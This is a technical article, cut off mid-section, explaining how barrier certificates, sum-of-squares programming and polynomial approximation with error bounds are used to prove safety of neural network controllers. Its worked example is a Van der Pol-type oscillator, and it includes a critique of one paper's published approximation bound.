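# Verifying neural network controllers with barrier certificates, polynomial abstraction and bilinear matrix inequalities

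## Background: what has to be proved, and the mathematics used to prove it

At each moment, a neural network controller takes in the state of a physical system, such as its position and speed, and outputs a control input, such as a steering angle or a motor voltage. Engineers usually train these controllers in simulation, adjusting the network until the simulated runs go well. Good runs do not prove that the system is safe, because it has infinitely many possible starting states and each run covers only one. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that the system, from any permitted start, never enters a forbidden set of states.

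A barrier certificate is one way to give such a proof. It is a function of the state that is nonnegative wherever the system may start and negative wherever it must never be, and the system's motion cannot change its value from nonnegative to negative. When polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial certificate by solving an optimisation problem over matrices. A neural network is not a polynomial, so *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the network with a polynomial plus a bounded error. It then solves for a certificate together with the largest starting region that the certificate covers.

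### The closed loop and the definition of safety

Take a car that keeps itself in its lane. Its state x has two parts, the offset from the centre of the lane and the heading relative to the road. Its control input u is the steering. The physical system under control, called the plant, obeys a differential equation

ẋ = f(x, u),

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The controller is a function u = k(x), in this case a neural network. Substituting one into the other gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, k(x)), in which the present state alone fixes what happens next. Yang and colleagues assume that f and k are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state a small change in the input produces at most a proportionate change in the output. Each starting state then has exactly one trajectory. Networks built from the usual smooth S-shaped units (sigmoid or tanh) meet the assumption.

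The problem also includes three sets of states. The domain Ψ contains the states under consideration. For the car, it could contain offsets of up to 3 metres on either side and headings within 45 degrees of straight ahead. The initial set Θ contains the states where the car may start, with an offset of at most 1 metre and a heading close to zero. The unsafe set Xᵤ contains the states the car must never reach, which are those with offsets of 2 metres or more. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory that starts in Θ can reach Xᵤ at a time t₁ > 0 while staying in Ψ from time 0 to t₁.

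The clause about staying in Ψ weakens the safety guarantee, because Yang and colleagues consider a trajectory only until it first leaves the domain. Suppose the car spins, and its heading passes 45 degrees while the offset is still 1 metre, so the trajectory leaves the domain. A second later the car straightens out and re-enters the domain 2.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Under the definition, this car is still safe. An engineer who wants a stronger guarantee has to either prove separately that the car never leaves the domain or count the edge of the domain as unsafe.

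### Three conditions, and why they suffice

Let B be a continuously differentiable function of the state. As the system moves, the value of B moves with it, and the chain rule gives the rate:

Ḃ(x) = (∂B/∂x₁)·f₁ + … + (∂B/∂xₙ)·fₙ,

where f₁, …, fₙ are the components of the closed-loop equation at x. This is the Lie derivative of B, which many papers write L_f B. Computing it takes the equation of motion and no solution of that equation. B is a barrier certificate if

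1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the initial set,
2. B(x) < 0 for every x in the unsafe set,
3. Ḃ(x) > 0 for every x in the domain at which B(x) = 0.

The states where B = 0 form a boundary, and the third condition means the system can cross it only towards positive B.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts in Θ, stays in Ψ and lies in Xᵤ at time t₁, and let b(t) be the value of B along it. Then b(0) ≥ 0 and b(t₁) < 0, so by continuity there is a last time s before t₁ at which b(s) = 0. Since b is negative from just after s until t₁, its slope at s cannot be positive. But that slope is Ḃ(x(s)), and x(s) is a state in the domain with B = 0, so condition 3 makes it positive. Hence no such trajectory exists.

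The argument places no limit on t₁, so the guarantee holds for as long as the trajectory stays in the domain. If the plant is uncertain, so that f depends on an unknown disturbance within a known range, the guarantee still holds provided condition 3 is met for every value in that range. A bounded error from approximating a neural network can be treated as such a disturbance.

### Origins, and the contrast with reachable sets

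*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the method for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. The name came from work a year earlier on testing nonlinear models against data. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) also covered random systems, for which the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. Barrier certificates were modelled on Lyapunov functions, the standard tool for proving that a system settles to rest. Both yield conclusions about every trajectory without solving for any of them.

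Most methods available in 2004 computed reachable sets instead. They start from the initial set and, at each time step, enclose all the states that trajectories could occupy. If none of the enclosures overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the last step. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reachable-set methods for neural controllers could establish safety only over a bounded time.

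Sometimes no bounded time is enough. Prajna and Jadbabaie studied the two-variable system

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + (p/3)x₁³ − x₂,

with p a constant somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The initial set was a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). For p = 1 the system has a saddle point at (√3, 0), an equilibrium that nearby trajectories approach along some directions and leave along others. It lies inside the initial disc. Trajectories that start ever closer to it take ever longer to get away, so whatever time the analyst chooses, some of them have hardly moved by then. Forward reachable sets over a finite time therefore cannot settle the question exactly. Prajna and Jadbabaie found a certificate of degree four that does settle it, for every p in the range. Yang and colleagues later added a control input to the same equations (with p = 1) and used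 them as their own worked example.

The states with B ≥ 0 form an invariant set, meaning that once the system is inside, it stays inside for as long as it remains in the domain. Any invariant set that contains the initial states and does not overlap the unsafe set is enough to prove safety. Prajna's (2005) doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, argues that looking for the smallest invariant set that contains the initial states is harder than necessary. The smallest set within a given family of shapes may be difficult to find, may not be unique, and may overlap the unsafe set even when a larger one does not.

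### Why the inequality must be strict

Condition 3 requires the Lie derivative to be strictly positive. Requiring only that it be nonnegative does not guarantee safety, as an example from Prajna's thesis shows. Let the state x be a single number with ẋ = 1, let the initial set be x ≤ −1 and the unsafe set x ≥ 1, and let B(x) = −x³. B is at least 1 on the initial set and at most −1 on the unsafe set. It is zero only at x = 0, where Ḃ = −3x² = 0, which the relaxed condition permits. Yet a state that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe set in two units of time. The cubic has zero slope where it crosses zero, so Ḃ is zero there whichever way the state is moving.

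The 2004 paper stated its theorem with the relaxed inequality, and Prajna's thesis used the strict one a year later. In 2018 Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues pointed out in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* that the original version is unsound in degenerate cases, and that a later survey had copied it. Prajna proves that the relaxed inequality is still sufficient when the domain is open, f is locally Lipschitz and the gradient of B is nonzero wherever B is zero. Requiring strict positivity is simpler, and a solver can enforce it by imposing Ḃ ≥ ε for some small positive constant ε.

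Sign conventions for barrier certificates differ between papers. The three conditions above follow Yang and colleagues. Prajna and Jadbabaie reverse the signs, with B ≤ 0 on the initial set, B > 0 on the unsafe set and B not increasing at the boundary. Replacing B with −B translates one convention into the other. Both are still in use, and *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) uses both. Its text describes a function that is nonnegative on the reachable states, but the theorem directly below has the signs reversed.

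### Sums of squares and the Gram matrix

Each barrier condition requires a function to be positive on a given set. Even deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is nonnegative everywhere is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles all large cases in reasonable time. A computer can instead search for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares (SOS), q₁² + … + qₘ², where each qᵢ is a polynomial. A polynomial written this way is never negative.

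The search runs through a matrix. Take

p(x₁, x₂) = x₁⁴ − x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴.

The minus sign leaves it unclear at first sight whether p can dip below zero. List the monomials of half the degree, z = (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²), and look for a symmetric matrix Q with p = zᵀQz. Matching coefficients fixes most of the entries, but not all. The monomial x₁²x₂² arises in two ways, as x₁² times x₂² and as x₁x₂ times itself, so its coefficient −1 can be divided between two places in the matrix. One number c remains free:

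```
        [ 1      0       c ]
Q(c) =  [ 0   −1 − 2c    0 ]
        [ c      0       1 ]
```

Every choice of c gives back the same polynomial. What matters is whether some choice makes Q positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. A matrix of that kind is a Gram matrix for p, and it splits into squares. The middle entry has to be nonnegative, which gives c ≤ −1/2. The four corner entries require c² ≤ 1. So every c from −1 to −1/2 works. Choosing c = −1 gives

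p = (x₁² − x₂²)² + (x₁x₂)²,

and p is never negative. Choosing c = −1/2 gives a different decomposition, (x₁² − ½x₂²)² + ¾x₂⁴, which is just as good. The obvious first guess, c = 0, puts −1 on the diagonal and fails, although nothing is wrong with the polynomial.

The entries of Q(c) are linear in the unknown c, with constant terms such as the −1 allowed. Requiring such a matrix to be positive semidefinite gives a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, so the midpoint of any two solutions is also a solution. In the example the set is an interval. Semidefinite programming, a branch of optimisation, solves LMIs efficiently even with many unknowns. The coefficients of p can also be unknowns, as long as they enter linearly, so a solver can look for a certificate and its proof at the same time.

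Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial, x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − 3x₁²x₂² + 1. Nonnegative polynomials are always sums of squares if they have one variable, are quadratics in any number of variables, or are quartics in two. Every polynomial that passes the sum-of-squares test is nonnegative, but outside these cases a nonnegative polynomial can fail it.

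### Multipliers: positivity on a set

The barrier conditions concern particular sets, and a sum of squares is nonnegative everywhere. Multipliers bridge the gap. Suppose the set consists of the points where g(x) ≥ 0, and suppose that

p = σ₀ + σ₁·g,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are both sums of squares. At any point of the set all the terms on the right are nonnegative, and so p is too. Outside the set g is negative and p may do as it likes. The polynomial σ₁ is the multiplier. For instance, 1 + x₁ is nonnegative on the unit disc, where g = 1 − x₁² − x₂², though not on the whole plane. The identity

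1 + x₁ = ½(1 + x₁)² + ½x₂² + ½g

proves it, with the constant ½ as the multiplier. A set defined by several inequalities gets one multiplier for each.

Requiring the multiplier form excludes almost nothing in principle. By Putinar's theorem, every polynomial strictly positive on a bounded set can be written in this form, provided the set's description includes an inequality that makes the boundedness explicit, such as R² − x₁² − … − xₙ² ≥ 0. However, the theorem gives no practical limit on the degree of the multipliers, and a solver needs a limit before it can start. According to Yang and colleagues, the degree that would guarantee success grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they fix a much smaller degree in advance.

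A case small enough to check by hand shows the effect of the cap. On the interval from 0 to 1, described by x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, the polynomial x(1 − x) is nonnegative. With constant multipliers a and b, the remainder x(1 − x) − ax − b(1 − x) has leading term −x², so it cannot be a sum of squares. With multipliers of degree two the proof is immediate:

x(1 − x) = (1 − x)²·x + x²·(1 − x).

A solver capped at degree zero would report failure on a true statement, and a capped search for barrier certificates can fail in the same way. Finding a certificate proves the system safe, but if the search fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe with a certificate of higher degree. Prajna proves that every safe system has a barrier certificate under certain technical conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a polynomial of low degree. He recommends starting with low degrees and raising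 them when the search fails.

Now the barrier conditions can go to a solver. Let the initial set be g ≥ 0, the domain h ≥ 0 and the unsafe set q ≥ 0, with one polynomial each for simplicity. It is enough that the following three expressions are sums of squares:

- B − σ·g
- Ḃ − λ·B − φ·h − ε₁
- −B − κ·q − ε₂

The multipliers σ, φ and κ must be sums of squares, but λ can be any polynomial, because condition 3 applies only to states where B is zero, and there the product λB is also zero. The small positive constants ε₁ and ε₂ turn "nonnegative" into "positive". The corresponding expression in the 2004 paper has no ε₁, so the computation has the same gap as the theorem.

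To see the conditions at work, strip the car down to its offset x and suppose that the steering sets the sideways speed directly, ẋ = u. Let the simple rule u = −x stand in for the network, so that the closed loop is ẋ = −x and the car drifts back to the centre. The initial set is 1 − x² ≥ 0 and the unsafe set x² − 4 ≥ 0. Try B = b − x² with b unknown. With σ = 1 the first expression is b − 1, a sum of squares when b ≥ 1. With κ = 1 the third is 4 − b − ε₂, which needs b to be slightly below 4. The Lie derivative is Ḃ = (−2x)(−x) = 2x², so with φ = 0 and a constant λ the second expression becomes

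(2 + λ)x² − (λb + ε₁).

Taking b = 2 and λ = −1 turns this into x² + 2 − ε₁, a sum of squares for any small ε₁. So B = 2 − x² is a certificate, and a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre never gets further than √2 metres away.

### When two unknowns multiply

That calculation was easy because λ and b were picked by hand. A solver has to treat both as unknown. The Gram matrix of the second expression, for the monomials 1 and x, is

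```
[ −λb − ε₁      0    ]
[     0       2 + λ  ]
```

and its first entry contains the product λb. With λ fixed at −1 the entry is b − ε₁, which is linear, and the requirement is an LMI. With both free it is a bilinear matrix inequality, or BMI: linear in each unknown when the other is held still, but not in the two together.

The solution set is no longer convex. With ε₁ = 0.1, the pairs λ = −1, b = 1 and λ = 1, b = −1 both satisfy the inequality, since −λb = 1 in each case. Their midpoint, λ = 0, b = 0, does not, because the first entry there is −0.1. The solutions form two separate pieces, and a solver that starts near one may never find the other. In this small problem, the first barrier condition requires b ≥ 1, which removes the piece where b is negative. With dozens of coefficients in B and dozens more in λ, there is no guarantee that the other conditions will leave a single piece.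 Solving BMIs is NP-hard in general, and solvers can stop at a local optimum.

One way around this is to fix λ before the search begins. Setting λ = 0 requires that B never decrease along trajectories anywhere in the domain, rather than only that it increase where B = 0. Under this stronger condition, a nonnegative Lie derivative is enough, because a quantity that never decreases cannot go from nonnegative to negative. The ε₁ can therefore be dropped, and it must be dropped if the domain contains an equilibrium, where Ḃ = 0 for every B. The average of two such certificates is also a certificate, so the search is convex.

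Prajna and Jadbabaie tried setting λ = 0 for a three-variable system with two modes and an unknown disturbance, and proved safety for disturbances of size up to 0.005. When they then let λ vary, solving for λ and B in turn, the proof covered disturbances up to 1. This 200-fold increase overstates how much fixing λ at zero weakens the result, because they deliberately started from a small disturbance. Still, the final proof needed a nonzero multiplier, and searching for one makes the problem bilinear.

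## The Van der Pol oscillator: replacing the network with a polynomial and an error bound

Yang and colleagues demonstrate their method on Prajna and Jadbabaie's two-variable system, with p = 1 and a control input u added:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + ⅓x₁³ − x₂ + u.

If x₁ is the position of a weight on a spring and x₂ is its velocity, then −x₁ + ⅓x₁³ is the force of the spring, −x₂ is friction, and u is the force that the controller adds. The spring force is zero at the saddle point, x₁ = √3 ≈ 1.73, and beyond it pushes the weight outwards. Yang and colleagues call this the Van der Pol system. The textbook Van der Pol oscillator has its nonlinear term in the friction instead of the spring, but the name does not affect the proof.

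The domain is the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −3 and 3. The weight may start anywhere in a disc of radius 1.1 around (1.5, 0), and it must never enter a disc of radius 1 around (−1, −1). The discs have the same centres as in 2004 but are more than twice as wide, which narrows the gap between them from 1.79 to 0.59. The zero boundary of a barrier certificate must pass through that gap. The initial disc also extends to x₁ = 2.6, well past √3. Without control, a weight released there moves outwards and leaves the domain, where the definition of safety no longer applies.

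Yang and colleagues train a neural network controller by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in simulation with a numerical reward. For this example, they report a network with two hidden layers of 20 sigmoid units each.

### Why a polynomial with an error band can stand in for the network

A sigmoid unit forms a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A tanh unit has the same shape between −1 and 1. With two hidden layers the controller is

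k(x) = w₃·σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where σ acts on each entry of a vector separately. This expression enters the Lie derivative of the certificate B:

Ḃ = (∂B/∂x₁)·x₂ + (∂B/∂x₂)·(−x₁ + ⅓x₁³ − x₂ + k(x)).

A sum-of-squares solver matches the coefficients of a finite list of monomials, and nested exponentials cannot be written as a finite sum of monomials. Truncating a power series does not solve the problem, because the series for tanh z converges only when |z| is below π/2, and the inputs of a trained unit can easily be larger.

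So Yang and colleagues instead write the input as u = p(x) + ε, where p is a polynomial and ε is an unknown number between −μ and μ. The bound μ satisfies |k(x) − p(x)| < μ at every state in the domain. They look for a B whose Lie derivative is positive wherever B = 0, for every ε in the interval. If the controller has several outputs, each one gets its own polynomial and bound.

A certificate of this kind is also valid for the network, because the error is a bounded disturbance and the condition holds for every value in the interval, including the actual error k(x) − p(x) at each state x. The two other barrier conditions constrain only the values of B on the initial and unsafe sets, so they do not depend on the controller. In the computation, ε is an additional variable alongside x₁ and x₂, and the inequality (ε + μ)(μ − ε) ≥ 0, which describes the interval, has its own multiplier.

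The error band makes certificates harder to find. In this plant ε changes Ḃ by (∂B/∂x₂)·ε, so it can lower Ḃ by as much as μ·|∂B/∂x₂|, and the certificate needs at least that much margin everywhere on its boundary. If μ is too large, the search can fail even though the network is safe. A μ that is too small is worse, because the solver can then return a valid certificate for a band of controllers that does not include the network. The bound has to hold only where B = 0, but B is unknown when the polynomial is chosen, so Yang and colleagues require the bound on the whole domain.

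### Bernstein polynomials and their error

Yang and colleagues take their polynomial from a classical family, the Bernstein polynomials. For a function f of one variable t between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d uses the values of f at d + 1 evenly spaced points:

P(t) = Σ f(c/d) · C(d, c) · tᶜ(1 − t)ᵈ⁻ᶜ, summed over c = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, c) is the number of ways to choose c things out of d. The factor that multiplies f(c/d) is the probability of getting exactly c heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t. So P(t) is the average value of f at the fraction of heads. After many tosses that fraction is nearly always close to t, and the average is close to f(t).

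With n variables there is a separate coin, with its own number of tosses, for each:

P(x) = Σ f(c₁/d₁, …, cₙ/dₙ) · ∏ⱼ C(dⱼ, cⱼ) · xⱼ^cⱼ · (1 − xⱼ)^(dⱼ−cⱼ),

where each cⱼ runs from 0 to dⱼ.

Building P requires only the network's outputs on a grid. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) had already used Bernstein polynomials in *ReachNN* to compute reachable sets for network controllers, partly for this reason. Taylor expansions require derivatives, which rules out networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of z and 0, so it has no derivative at z = 0.

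The picture of coin tosses also leads to the error bound. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, so that its values at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The fraction of heads has a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)/d), which is never more than 1/(2√d), and its average distance from t cannot exceed the standard deviation. Multiplying by L bounds the error in one variable. In several variables the squared deviations add up, and the result is the formula that Yang and colleagues use:

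|P(x) − f(x)| ≤ (L/2)·√(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ).

Take f(t) = |t − ½|, which has a corner in the middle and L = 1. At degree two the sample values are ½, 0 and ½, so

P(t) = ½(1 − t)² + ½t² = t² − t + ½.

The largest error is at t = ½, where f is 0 and P is 0.25. The formula gives ½·√½ ≈ 0.354, so the bound holds here and is not much larger than the actual error. But halving the bound requires four times the degree. The formula guarantees an error of at most 0.05 from degree 100, while the actual error first falls below 0.05 at degree 64.

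Other polynomials do much better at low degree. The quadratic 2(t − ½)² + 1/16 stays within 0.0625 of |t − ½| on the whole interval, a quarter of the Bernstein error. Bernstein polynomials come with a ready-made error bound, but they can be much less accurate than the best polynomial of the same degree.

The formula holds on the unit box, where every variable runs from 0 to 1. For any other box, with lower limits lⱼ and upper limits uⱼ, one first rescales each variable to tⱼ = (xⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ). If the domain is not a box, one encloses it in a box before rescaling. For the Van der Pol domain, tⱼ = (xⱼ + 3)/6. The network's output then changes by the same amount over a sixth of the distance, so L becomes six times as large.

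This factor matters less for Huang and colleagues, who compute reachable sets over a bounded time. At every control step, they build a new polynomial over the small box of states that the system could then occupy, and rescaling a narrow box shrinks L instead of enlarging it. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, use one polynomial for the whole domain.

### How steep a network can be

The formula is only as good as the estimate of L. Yang and colleagues cite three earlier papers on estimating L, but do not report its value for their own network.

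The simplest estimate goes through the network layer by layer. A weight matrix stretches the distance between two points by at most a certain factor, its norm. A sigmoid unit multiplies small differences by at most ¼, its slope at the steepest point, and a tanh unit by at most 1. For two hidden layers of sigmoid units this gives

L ≤ ‖w₃‖ · ¼‖W₂‖ · ¼‖W₁‖.

The bound is always valid but often much too large. It would be exact only if every unit were at its steepest at once and the direction each layer stretches most lined up with the direction the next layer stretches most. It also does not account for cancellation. For example, a network with one input could have two identical tanh units, each with input weight 1, and add their outputs with weights 1 and −1. The output is zero everywhere, so the true constant is 0, but the product of the norms is √2·√2 = 2.

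For a fixed degree, the error bound μ is proportional to L, and the degree needed for a given error grows with L². If the estimate of L is ten times too high, either μ is ten times larger, in which case there may be no certificate to find, or the polynomial needs a hundred times the degree.

Working on a small region helps. If one can show that the input of a sigmoid unit stays far from zero throughout the region, the unit's slope there is well below ¼. Huang and colleagues estimate L with a forward analysis that follows the range of possible values through the network. They also bound the error by adaptive sampling, which they report is more accurate in practice than the general formula. Their method was at least as accurate as two rival tools, Sherlock and Verisig, but took longer.

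Measuring how much the output changes between sampled points gives only a lower limit on L, since the network may be steeper in between. This limit can be used to test an error bound but not to prove one.

### Testing the published bound of 0.05

For the first network that they trained on the Van der Pol problem, Yang and colleagues print the polynomial

p(x) = 0.0142x₁ + 0.0092x₂ − 0.0205x₁² + 0.0077x₁x₂ + 0.0340x₂² + 0.0246x₁³ + 0.0018x₁²x₂ − 0.0820x₁x₂² + 0.0435x₂³

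and the bound μ = 0.05. They write that they computed it "via Bernstein polynomials". They do not give the degrees d₁ and d₂ or explain how they obtained 0.05. The arithmetic below is not theirs, but it uses only the figures that they printed.

On the left edge of the domain, the cubic equals 2.81 at (−3, 3) and −0.89 at (−3, 0). If the network is within 0.05 of it at both points, the network's output changes by at least 3.70 − 0.10 = 3.60 over a distance of 3. So L is at least 1.2, or 7.2 on the unit box. For degree three in each variable, the formula then gives at least

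(7.2/2)·√(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.9.

That is nearly sixty times the published bound, and larger than any output of the cubic in the domain. For the formula to give a bound of 0.05, both degrees would have to be about 10,400, for a polynomial of up to 108 million terms. Alternatively, one could keep degree three and cut the domain into about 3,500 squares, each with its own polynomial. All these figures are underestimates, because a closer pair of points, (−3, 2.5) and (−3, 3), shows that L must be at least 2.3.

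The formula covers the worst case, so the actual error of a Bernstein polynomial could be much smaller than 2.9. Here, though, it cannot be as small as 0.05. On the left edge, a Bernstein polynomial of degree three in each variable depends only on the network's outputs at four points:

| Point on the left edge | Value of the printed cubic | Weight in the Bernstein value at (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
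| (−3, −3) | 0.45 | 1/8 |
| (−3, −1) | −0.66 | 3/8 |
| (−3, 1) | −0.57 | 3/8 |
| (−3, 3) | 2.81 | 1/8 |

The weighted average of the four values is −0.05. If the network is within 0.05 of the cubic everywhere, its Bernstein polynomial at (−3, 0) lies between about −0.10 and 0, while the network's output there lies between −0.94 and −0.84. The Bernstein polynomial would then differ from the network's output by at least 0.74, so the printed cubic cannot be the degree-three Bernstein polynomial of a network that stays within 0.05 of it.

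The printed polynomial's terms also suggest that it was fitted to sampled outputs rather than constructed as a Bernstein polynomial. A Bernstein polynomial of degree three in each of two variables generally has 16 terms, up to x₁³x₂³. The printed polynomial has nine, all of total degree three or less. A general cubic fitted to sampled outputs would have these nine terms plus a constant.

The 0.05 bound could still be correct, since a cubic from some other fit could be that close to the network, just as the better quadratic was closer to |t − ½|. But the Bernstein formula would not apply to that cubic, so the bound would need its own proof. Without one, a certificate computed from these numbers covers every controller within 0.05 of the cubic, but the trained network has not been proved to be one of them. *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via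 Approximations* (Sha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the polynomial system only to find a candidate certificate and leaves the proof to a separate check.

### Fitting first and checking on a mesh

Several of the same researchers later published a method that does prove its bound for a fitted polynomial. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) run simulations, record the network's outputs along the trajectories, and fit a quadratic or cubic p(x) by least squares, which gives no error bound. They then solve for the largest γ that still permits a barrier certificate for every controller between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ, and afterward check that the network stays inside this band. Because they already know how much error the certificate allows, they don't need to make the polynomial more accurate than that.

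To check the bound, they divide the domain into small cells and compute the gap |k(x₀) − p(x₀)| at the centre x₀ of each cell. Elsewhere in the cell, the gap can be larger by at most L·r, where r is the distance from the centre to a corner and L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the polynomial in that cell. If the gap at the centre plus L·r is no more than γ, the whole cell passes. If every cell passes, the bound holds at every state in the domain.

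Anyone who has the network's weights could use the same check to settle whether the Van der Pol bound holds. Suppose the gap is at most 0.04 at every centre, and let L be 6, of which the cubic accounts for 2.9 at its steepest point. To prove a bound of 0.05, L·r must be at most 0.01, so the cells can be about 0.0024 wide, and about 6.5 million of them cover the domain. A computer can evaluate a network with 40 hidden units that many times in seconds, and the polynomial can stay a cubic.

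More variables quickly make this impractical. With the same L and tolerance, a third variable would multiply the number of cells by several thousand. Local Lipschitz constants allow larger cells where the network is nearly flat, and a certificate that tolerates a wide band also allows larger cells. Zeng and colleagues verified a system with seven variables, but they attribute their method's inefficiency to dividing the state space.

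### Controllers with random weights

The networks in that study were Bayesian neural networks, in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Drawing a value for each weight produces an ordinary network. The spread of outputs between draws indicates how uncertain the output is, which can be useful in situations unlike the training data. Random weights also make verification harder, because some draws may give an unsafe controller. The usual bell-shaped distributions have no outer limit, so no proof can cover every draw.

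Zeng and colleagues therefore look for a set of safe weights. They fit the polynomial to the network with each weight set to its average value, and compute γ as before. Then they randomly sample up to 5,000 sets of weights and put a small box around each one. They run the cell check on all the weights in a box at once, using the largest gap that any of them produces at the centre of the cell. If a box passes in every cell, they add it to the safe set.

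As long as the weights stay in the safe set, the closed loop is guaranteed to be safe over unlimited time, even if the weights vary continuously while the system runs. This guarantee is not probabilistic. The percentages that Zeng and colleagues report are the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the safe set, so they measure how much of the original controller remains usable rather than the chance of an accident.

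On three test systems from earlier work by Lechner and colleagues, with two networks for each, the safe sets had probabilities from 82% to 99%, compared with at most 45% for the earlier method. The difference was greatest when all layers had random weights, and in one such case the probability rose from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ to 90%. The earlier method used a single box around the average weights, extending half a standard deviation to either side in this case. The chance that every weight falls inside such a box shrinks with each weight added. Many small boxes can follow the distribution more closely.

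Zeng and colleagues also tested six nonlinear systems with two to seven variables, controlled by networks with a single hidden layer of 16 ReLU units. The probabilities were between 95% and 98%. All the polynomials were quadratic, and the tolerated half-widths γ ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. These values are not directly comparable with the 0.05 of the Van der Pol example, because the units of the control input differ from system to system. They show that a certificate can sometimes hold even when the approximation is rough.

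### Bounds from random samples

Random sampling avoids the explosion in the number of cells, at the price of a weaker statement. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Reinforcement Learning and PAC Approximation*, fit the polynomial in this way. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee from learning theory. *Learning-Aided Reach-Avoid Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses the same technique and sets out the details. One draws K states x₁, …, x_K at random from the domain and solves for the coefficients of p that make the number e as small as possible, subject to

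|k(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ)| ≤ e at every sampled state.

The unknowns enter linearly, so this is a linear program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem. With confidence 1 − η, the error then exceeds e on no more than a fraction ϵ of the domain, provided that

ϵ ≥ (2/K)·(ln(1/η) + κ),

where κ is the number of coefficients plus one. If e turns out too large, one raises the degree and solves again.

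A cubic in two variables has ten coefficients, so κ = 11. Getting ϵ = 1% with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong (η = 10⁻⁶) takes about 5,000 samples, compared with the 6.5 million cells above. The formula does not depend on the steepness of the network, and it depends on the number of state variables only because more variables mean more coefficients.

But 1% of the Van der Pol domain is an area of 0.36, as large as a disc of radius 0.34. The formula does not bound the error in that area, and the area's location is unknown. If the boundary B = 0 runs through it, the certificate's third condition may fail for the network there. Trajectories also do not visit states at random, so many of them may pass through the same small region. A PAC bound on the error therefore cannot replace μ in a proof that the network is safe.

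Zeng and colleagues make the polynomial the controller and search for a certificate for the closed loop that contains it. The proof needs no error bound because the polynomial is the controller being verified. The approximation error affects only how much of the network's learned behaviour the polynomial keeps. The 2026 paper describes the trained network as an "intermediate artifact" that guides the construction of the polynomial. On its four test systems with four to six variables, the final controllers have degree one, although the networks that guided them have two hidden layers of 256 units. These systems include random disturbances, so the certificates give lower bounds on the probability of reaching a target safely. The guarantee applies only to the polynomial controller, so an engineer who has to keep the network gets no guarantee from this method.

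### Polynomial constraints on each unit

It is also possible to bound the units of the network one at a time instead of fitting a polynomial to its output. Huang and Lin (2024), in *Construction of Barrier Certificates for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, do this with sector constraints, which confine the graph of a unit to the area between two straight lines. For example, v = tanh z always lies between 0 and z, so

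v·(z − v) ≥ 0

for every z. This is a polynomial inequality even though tanh is not a polynomial. A constraint that holds for all z is a global one. If z is known to stay between −1 and 1, a tighter local constraint is available, because v then lies between 0.76z and z:

(v − 0.76z)·(z − v) ≥ 0.

Huang and Lin compare global constraints, local constraints and a version that overlays several sectors. They add each set of inequalities to the barrier conditions using multipliers and solve the resulting sum-of-squares problem. They then examine how the choice of constraint affects whether the solver finds a certificate.

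A certificate found this way applies to the network itself and requires neither μ nor a global Lipschitz constant. For a local constraint, one must first prove that z stays in the assumed range. The usual form of the technique also adds a variable to the polynomials for the output of each hidden unit. The Van der Pol controller has two layers of 20 units, so this would add 40 variables to a problem that has two. The constraints also allow each unit to take any value within its sector, and this slack can build up from layer to layer until no certificate covers all the allowed combinations.

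## The same oscillator: finding the certificate and the largest safe starting region

If the Van der Pol network stays within 0.05 of the printed cubic, the closed loop is a polynomial system with one unknown number, ε, and a solver can search for a barrier certificate. Yang and colleagues let the size of the starting disc vary and look for the largest one that a certificate can cover. If that disc contains the required starting disc, the proof is complete. If it is smaller, they still have a proof for part of the required disc, and a certificate that can guide the retraining of the network.

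### Starting regions of a fixed shape

To measure the size of a region with one number, Yang and colleagues fix its centre and proportions and scale it by a factor γ. A box with centre c and half-widths b₁, …, bₙ becomes

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ γ·bᵢ for every i.

An ellipsoid is a unit ball that a matrix A has stretched and turned, moved to a centre c. Its scaled version is the set of points

x = c + γ·A·v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

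In both families, γ = 1 gives the original set. The solver requires polynomial inequalities, so the box becomes n inequalities, (γbᵢ)² − (xᵢ − cᵢ)² ≥ 0, each with its own multiplier, while an ellipsoid needs only one inequality and one multiplier.

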